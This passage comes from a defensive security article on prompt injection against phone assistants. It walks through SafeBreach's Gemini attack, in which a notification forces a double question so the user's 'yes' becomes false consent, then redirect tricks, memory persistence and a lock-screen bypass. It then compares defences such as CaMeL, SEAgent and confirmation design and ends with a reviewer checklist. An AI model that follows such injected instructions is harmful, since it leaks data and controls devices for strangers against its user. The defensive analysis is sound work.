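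The lower ratings rested on the assumption that an attacker would need specialised hardware and months of preparation. Google's defences differed somewhat from those in the paper, but Yair, one of its three authors, soon got past them with ordinary messages. He reported the new attack to Google on August 17, 2025, and his employer, SafeBreach, explained how it worked in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026).

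Gemini could read a user's notifications aloud, so anyone who could trigger a notification, for example by sending a text or a WhatsApp message, could add text to the conversation. The attacker did not need an app on the phone. Even without starting another tool, an injected instruction could make Gemini make up a message and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts, whose name the attacker did not have to know.

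Google had blocked the earlier trick of waiting for a word such as "thanks", and Gemini refused every time Yair tested it. But Gemini did open a window if it had first asked whether the user wanted it opened and the user had answered "yes". Yair inferred that the safeguard checked for the user's agreement by comparing their latest reply with Gemini's latest message.

The attack made Gemini ask two questions at once, one requesting permission to do what the attacker wanted and one that was harmless. The user noticed only the harmless question because the other was either in a language they did not know or in part of the message that Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. When the user said "yes", the safeguard accepted the answer as consent to the attacker's request. Samsung's reset app had similarly accepted a message from any app as the user's confirmation.

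Voice made the attack easier because Gemini turned on the microphone after asking a question and waited for an answer, and a driver might never look at the screen. A reviewer should compare the question the assistant records with what the user hears, and test how the assistant handles a "yes" that could answer more than one question.

With this false consent, Yair could again control devices in the home and stream video through Zoom. To reach Zoom, he also had to get past a new check on web addresses. Gemini checked that the first address was on a safe domain, but then followed a redirect from it into the Zoom app without asking the user. As with BadResolve on Android, the system opened a different destination from the one it had checked.

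The attack could also outlast the conversation. Yair made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task that read the user's recent messages every day. Because the memory belonged to the user's account, a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on a computer or smart speaker. A reviewer who clears only the current conversation after a test could leave these changes in place.

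Google confirmed on November 14, 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. It made the changes on its servers, so users did not have to update their phones. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence of real-world use. A classifier is meant to catch malicious messages. It doesn't by itself ensure that a user's "yes" approves only one specific action, so a reviewer should test the confirmation separately.

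### Texts from a locked phone

A lock-screen flaw reported in July 2026 let a person holding someone else's locked Android phone send a text through Gemini. The phone asked for a PIN, but pressing two on-screen buttons at the same time skipped this step. The person asked Gemini directly to send the text, without using prompt injection.

The flaw also overrode the owner's choices about permissions. According to Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026), it worked even if the owner had turned off Gemini's access to Messages, and it could restore access to WhatsApp. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) adds that WhatsApp appeared as connected in the settings after the owner unlocked the phone. A reviewer should check whether the locked phone sends a message and whether the attempt changes any permissions.

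Google said the flaw was not specific to its Pixel phones, but it did not list the affected models. ETV Bharat's *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages* (2026) mentions a Samsung owner who could not reproduce it, and reports that *The Register*, a technology news site, had received complaints about lock-screen bypasses since May. Gizchina says that Google itself had known since May.

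On July 20, ETV Bharat reported that Google had a fix and planned to deploy it fully that week. On July 23, Privacy Guides still described the fix as forthcoming and mentioned a second bypass, which used Gemini's Deep Research feature. Neither report confirms that the fix reached every affected phone. Owners who are unsure can turn off Gemini on the lock screen, and a reviewer should test the current build.

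The fix belongs in ordinary code rather than in the language model. Gemini did what the person asked, and so would a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions. Immediately before the code sends the message or restores a permission, it has to confirm that the owner has unlocked the phone. It should not rely on an earlier screen having asked for the PIN.

### Content planted on the screen

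An assistant that operates apps by looking at the screen can also encounter instructions there. In *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), Liu, Ye and colleagues tested this with AgentHazard, a tool that changes what existing apps display. They limited the changes to content an outsider without special privileges could plausibly supply.

One part of the benchmark had 58 tasks that agents carried out on a simulated phone. The other used 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps to test which action an agent chose in a single situation. Together, the two parts contained more than 3,000 attack scenarios. Across seven phone agents and five underlying models, the planted content misled the agents 28.8% of the time on average.

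This average doesn't measure how often a current assistant would become a confused deputy. The agents date from 2025, and an agent that presses the wrong button may only fail at its task, without buying anything or sending a private message for whoever planted the text. A reviewer should therefore record whether the agent was distracted and which protected action, if any, followed.

Android's usual checks would not reveal why the agent tapped, because the tap looks the same to the app whether the user's request or a stranger's text led to it.

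### The dispute over the term

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant that follows injected text is a confused deputy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the term only when an authenticated user asks for something that the user has no right to access. If R is the set of permitted accesses, their definition requires both of the following:

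- (user, target) ∉ R: the user may not access the target.
- (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent may.

In one example, an employee asks a company's assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, so it should have used the employee's permissions rather than its own.

They instead classify the calendar attack as indirect prompt injection, which requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. The narrow definition of a confused deputy does not apply because the owner of a house has the right to open its windows.

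*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more broadly, to include prompt injection, where an assistant follows untrusted content using the user's authority. The paper treats the person behind that content as the relevant requester, rather than the user who started the conversation.

Gallo's four conditions support the broader use. The sender of the invitation cannot open the window, Gemini can, the sender supplies an instruction, and Gemini opens the window as a result. The third condition fits least well, because an invitation is normally a request to the user, not the assistant. But the sender wrote the invitation's title for Gemini to follow, and Gemini treated it as a request. The table applies both definitions to the cases in this section.

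| Case | Gallo's four conditions | Authenticated user who lacks the right |
|---|---|---|
| An app plays a spoken command | Met: the app could not place the call itself | Not met: the app is not the user |
| A malicious accessibility service operates a banking app | Debatable: the user let the service press buttons | Not met: the user may use the account |
| A calendar invitation opens a window | Met: the sender had no access to it | Not met: the user may open it |
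| A notification turns a "yes" into consent | Met: the sender could not take the action | Not met: the user may take it |
| A stranger sends a text from a locked phone | Met: the stranger had no right to send it | Not met: the stranger is not authenticated |
| Planted screen content leads to a purchase | Met: its author could not spend the user's money | Not met: the user may make the purchase |
| An employee asks for everyone's salaries | Met | Met |

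None of the phone cases meets the narrow definition. A personal phone usually has one owner, who is entitled to do almost everything the assistant can do. The definition would apply more often to a work phone whose assistant can access company records that the employee isn't allowed to see.

Different definitions suggest different repairs. Making the assistant use only the user's permissions would fix the salary case but would not stop any of the attacks on Gemini. Calling those attacks confused-deputy attacks draws attention to the sender's lack of authority, and the assistant could account for that by limiting what it does in response to content it reads. However, the two groups of researchers have more similar approaches than their terms suggest, since Siu and colleagues also ask where an instruction came from and whether the action serves the user's task.

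Both questions are necessary because users often want an assistant to follow outside text. If someone asks an assistant to follow a recipe, the recipe's author may decide the oven temperature. But Siu and colleagues call it a violation when a recipe page tells a shopping assistant which of the user's payment cards to use, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. This conflicts with their overall formula, which allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task.

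Gallo's idea of designation handles the example better because the user asked for a purchase but the web page picked the card, just as Hardy's customer picked the billing file. A reviewer should therefore check who chose each important detail of an action, such as the card, the recipient or the link, as well as who asked for the action.

The cause of an action is harder to establish in a language model than in an ordinary app. On Android, a reviewer can trace an intent through the code to a protected call. A language model combines the user's words, earlier messages and outside content, and nobody has a perfect way to determine which of them it treated as an instruction.

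A reviewer can test the assistant by running the same task with and without the outside content and comparing its actions, which Nassi and colleagues suggest as a defence. Since a model's answers can vary between runs, each version needs several trials. If the protected action appears much more often with the content, the content probably caused it. The tests should continue for several turns after the assistant reads the content, because the calendar attack did nothing until the user's next reply.

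## Limiting what an assistant can do for the content it reads

Suppose a phone assistant can read notifications, send texts, open links and control home devices. The user asks it to read out three new notifications. In the first, a friend, Maya, asks what time dinner is. The second contains a login code from the user's bank. The third is from a stranger and looks like a parcel notice, but it ends with an instruction to text the bank's code to the stranger's number and open the living-room window. A good defence would stop both actions and still let the user hear the messages and answer Maya.

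### Why checking the caller fails

Many fixes for Android apps check who is calling. Here, as with the recipe in Lisa's email, the caller is the user's own authorised assistant, so the call would pass such a check.

Surapani and colleagues separate two kinds of record that a system needs. The first shows who gave authority to whom, and would link the user to the assistant and the assistant to the home-control app. The second shows where content came from, and only this one would include the stranger. A caller check uses only the first. Siu and colleagues add that a system can't tell whether an instruction is legitimate from its wording alone, because the same instruction to delete a file may be legitimate from the user and a violation from a web page.

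Checking who sent a request still helps when the sender is a program. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent from an outside developer that sent a trusted smart-lock agent an instruction to unlock the front door. The lock agent carried it out, but the system could identify which agent had sent the instruction and could have refused it.

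### Whether a model can learn to ignore the stranger

Developers could instead try to make the model ignore instructions in notifications. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that they can't rely on this.

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. Training a model to favour the user's instructions, or marking notifications as data, makes attacks harder but doesn't create a firm boundary. David C therefore calls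 a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the harm a confused model can do. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The best reply comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere. They also expect persistent attackers to keep fooling models, but they don't conclude that this makes the whole assistant unsafe. An operating system checks an app's requests from outside instead of trusting the app to behave well, and the researchers want ordinary code to check a model's requests in the same way. That code could then keep the window shut even if the stranger confused the model.

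David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, so the disagreement is mainly about how much these safeguards can achieve. Deciding what the code should allow is difficult because an assistant's task changes with every request, whereas an Android developer can choose permissions for an app with a fixed purpose.

### Reducing authority after reading

IPC Inspection reduced an app's permissions after it received a message from another app, but not after it received a reply to its own request. Notifications reach an assistant as replies, because the assistant requests them and Android returns the text. IPC Inspection would therefore not reduce the assistant's permissions when it received a notification containing a stranger's instruction. A version for assistants would have to reduce permissions after replies too.

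David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In the notation used for IPC Inspection, if assistant A reads text by writer W at time t, then:

Pₜ(A) = Pₜ₋₁(A) ∩ P(W)

The stranger has no right to send texts from the user's phone or control the user's home, so the assistant would lose the authority to do either after reading the parcel message. The attack would then fail even if the model followed all the message's instructions.

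The user would lose a lot too. The assistant couldn't carry out the request "Read my notifications, then tell Maya seven o'clock", although the stranger had nothing to do with the reply. Reading Maya's own message would also block the reply, since she can't send texts from the user's phone either. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

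The system also has to decide when to restore the assistant's authority. The stranger's message could contain an instruction to wait for the next request, much as in the calendar attack on Gemini, so restoring authority is safe only when the model no longer has the text. Clearing the conversation may not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

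Ji and colleagues built a more selective version called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, meaning the system enforces its rules regardless of the model's output. Developers label each tool with attributes such as whether it returns unverified outside content and how sensitive its actions are. SEAgent records how information moves between tools and agents, and checks this record before each action. One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read unverified outside content. With this rule, the assistant could still check the weather after reading the parcel message but could not open the window.

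SEAgent clears the conversation after each request. If a later request needs earlier information, SEAgent restores the relevant entries together with the record of where they came from.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a separate test, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of 214 ordinary tasks. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this could let an attacker's planted instructions through.

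The low error rate may not carry over to notifications, because the same rule could block every reply to Maya that followed her message. The label also has to reflect who wrote the text. A developer might label notifications as local because the phone stores them. The rule would then not apply, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers.

### Reading in a separate instance

IPC Inspection handled requests from other apps in a separate instance of the receiving app, with fewer permissions. Willison proposed a similar arrangement for language models in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools. Outside text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

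In the example, the quarantined model would read the notifications and write the words the phone speaks. Even if the stranger's instruction took control of this model, the model could not open the window or send the bank's code. The user could then say "Tell Maya seven o'clock", and the privileged model could send the text because it would not have read the stranger's message.

The stranger could still affect what the user hears. The quarantined model might leave out Maya's message or make up a different one, as Gemini did in SafeBreach's attack. Using a separate instance of the model to read each notification would prevent the parcel message from changing Maya's, and ordinary code could supply the senders' names.

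The request "Answer Maya's question" no longer works, because the privileged model has no access to the question. The quarantined model could draft an answer, but the system would then need a safe way to use text from a model that a stranger may have influenced.

### Fixing the actions before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, provides a way to do this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

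1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the result. The privileged model does not receive instructions from it.
4. The interpreter labels each stored value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, security policies can use these labels to allow or refuse the call.

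CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but they describe data and do not authorise access to a resource as Hardy's capabilities do.

For "Read out my notifications", the plan would be to fetch the notifications, have the quarantined model prepare them, and speak the result. It would have no step for sending a text or opening a window, and the stranger could not add one. For "Read out my notifications and answer Maya's question from my calendar", the plan would also include a text to Maya. The stranger could not change the recipient, because the user named her, but might be able to influence the wording.

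A fixed plan offers less protection if the user lets a message decide an important detail. Ji and colleagues tested a CaMeL assistant whose owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker added a different ID to the message. The assistant followed its plan and gave the attacker access. As with Hardy's compiler, the attacker had chosen the target of an action that the system allowed. A policy could refuse any ID that came from a message, but it would also refuse the owner's genuine request.

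In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran CaMeL with and without its policies on two models, and their own agent, Randori, on three. Randori's planning model can approve using a particular piece of outside data in a sensitive action, but only before it has seen any real data.

| System | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Successful attacks |
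|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| CaMeL with policies | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| Randori | 103 of 144 (72%) | 2 of 1,296 runs |

The fixed plan stopped almost every attack by itself, while the policies nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action the plan would not normally include. One example is the stranger's attempt to open a window while the user listens to notifications. Policies matter more when the user wants the assistant to act on a message's contents.

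Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. On a phone, the equivalent request would be "Do whatever the parcel message asks". Code outside the model can block or allow such a payment, although it can't tell whether the instructions are genuine. David C's warning is most convincing for requests like this. But when the user chooses both the action and its target, these results support the reply that a system can be safe even if its model is easily confused.

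That depends on the code tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL:

- It labels a variable when secret information causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can also reveal the secret.
- Inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text can remove the untrusted label.
- CaMeL retries failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

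Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before it runs. One of their rules forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients. With a similar rule for texts, a plan to reply to whoever sent the parcel message would fail the check before the phone did anything, and the model could try to write a safer one. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Several agents and screens full of surprises

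Some assistants, such as Gemini, divide the work among several agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In the paper's example, a user asked the assistant to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the information to an outsider. The main agent kept to its plan but put the summary inside its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent treated all of this text as a request from its user, so it planned the email as well.

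Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model sees the instructions but not the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none of 4,745 runs with multi-CaMeL. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without these defences, so the benchmark probably doesn't represent the strongest attacks.

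Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before they saw any results. On a phone, an assistant might read Maya's question and find that it needed an app its plan did not include.

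An attacker can display false information that steers the assistant into an unsuitable branch of its plan. A fixed plan can't prevent this, because the branch is already part of it. The problem is bigger for assistants that operate apps through the screen, since they have to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and changed layouts. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), their plans need about ten times as many actions and branches as AgentDojo's. About half the steps are fallbacks that do not run on a given occasion.

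### Checking the details of each action

These defences need code that checks an action just before it happens, and popular software for building agents often lacks it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether the agent was authorised to use the particular values in a request, such as the account that should receive a payment. In a test with LangChain, a fixed output standing in for a compromised model changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

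Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, similarly found no built-in limits on a hijacked agent in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and only partial ones in the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. Their company, VotalAI, sells a product that addresses this problem, but Mellafe Zuvic's separate study supports their main finding.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocks any action the operator's policy does not explicitly allow. It checks the tool, the values and any payment limit, and can require a key that prevents the same request from running twice. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that could adapt after each refusal. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", because this value did not count as greater than the limit. A reviewer should therefore test such unusual values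 too.

In the notification example, a list of approved recipients would stop the assistant from texting the bank's code to the stranger. The assistant could still open the living-room window, because the window is an approved device and nothing in the request shows who wanted it open. So the system also needs a fixed plan or a record of what the assistant has read.

The model must not be able to add the stranger's number to the approved list. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes giving agents short-lived capabilities for each task, such as permission to read one folder for five minutes. This is close to Hardy's solution, but the agent requests the capability itself. An assistant would have to make this request before reading any messages, or the stranger could influence what it asked for.

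Developers should test these checks separately from the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the attacker's action directly into an agent's work, as if the attacker controlled the model completely. Separate testing matters because a developer may later switch to a cheaper model. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised actions 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models.

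An agent can still be useful when each of its actions is checked. *Bounded Agents* compares two access-control systems, Progent and APC. In AgentDojo tests with live models, no attack succeeded against either system, and agents using them still completed about 59% of the banking tasks and 87–88% of the office tasks while under attack.

### What a "yes" has to cover

By asking the user for confirmation, the assistant can carry out requests that the other defences would block, such as replying to Maya after it has read all three notifications. But a "yes" protects the user only if they meant it for the action that follows. Gemini once accepted a "yes" that the user had meant for a different, harmless question.

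A useful confirmation would read, "Text Maya 'Dinner is at seven'?" For the stranger's request, it would read, "Text your bank login code to a number that isn't in your contacts? The assistant has just read a message from this number." Ordinary code should write these questions from the pending action, because a model that has read the stranger's message might describe the action misleadingly.

The code then has to connect the answer to that action:

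- **Exact details.** The approval covers one action with the recipient, message, link or device that the user saw. If any of these changes, the assistant asks again.
- **One question.** The assistant asks nothing else until the user has answered, and speaks the whole question if the user might not be looking at the screen.
- **One use.** The approval expires after a short time and can't authorise the action twice.
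- **The right person.** If the action requires an unlocked phone, the code checks the lock immediately before it acts.

SEAgent's confirmation has some of these features. It shows how the information reached the action, briefly explains the risk and refuses by default. However, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern. If the saved pattern specifies only that a notification led to a text, choosing this option for a reply to Maya could also approve a later text to the stranger. A saved approval should therefore include the recipient.

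Links need the same care as texts, because opening an address can send information to whoever controls it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent normally asked before running many commands that could send data, but not before running `ping`, which tests a network connection. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent put secret keys into the address it looked up, which revealed them to the attacker.

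The assistant should ask only about actions that the user's request could reasonably involve, so that questions stay rare. "Read out my notifications" needs no confirmation, because the assistant should not send anything or control any device for that request. A reviewer should also check that the assistant actually asks when it should. Semgrep points out that the Model Context Protocol only recommends ("SHOULD") that a person oversee certain requests to a model.

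The table compares the four approaches in the notification example.

| Approach | What it blocks | Useful request it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce authority after reading | Both the text to the stranger and opening the window | "Read my notifications, then tell Maya seven o'clock" | The instruction returns through saved memory |
| Read in an instance without tools | Both actions | "Answer Maya's question" | The stranger changes what the user hears |
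| Fix the actions before reading | Both actions, since neither is in the plan | "Deal with anything urgent" | A message supplies the wrong recipient or device |
| Ask the user | Any action the user refuses | None, but frequent questions are a nuisance | The user agrees by mistake |

The most practical combination for a phone assistant is to commit to its actions before reading any messages, read the messages in a model instance without tools, and ask the user when a message determines an important detail. Most everyday requests would then work without the assistant having to ask the user anything.

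### A checklist for reviewing a phone assistant

1. List everything the assistant can do, including opening links, saving memories and scheduling tasks.
2. List everywhere that other people can put text it will read, such as notifications, invitations, shared files and app screens.
3. For each common request, write down the actions it needs. Confirm that code outside the model refuses all others.
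4. Insert a harmful action directly into the model's output and check that the code blocks it.
5. For each recipient, link, device and payment, find out whether the user or a message chose it.
6. Follow a stranger's text through other agents, saved memory and the next few requests. Check that the system still treats it as untrusted.
7. Test each confirmation by changing a detail after the "yes", asking two questions at once and locking the phone.
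8. Try ordinary requests, such as replying to a friend, and count how many the defences block.
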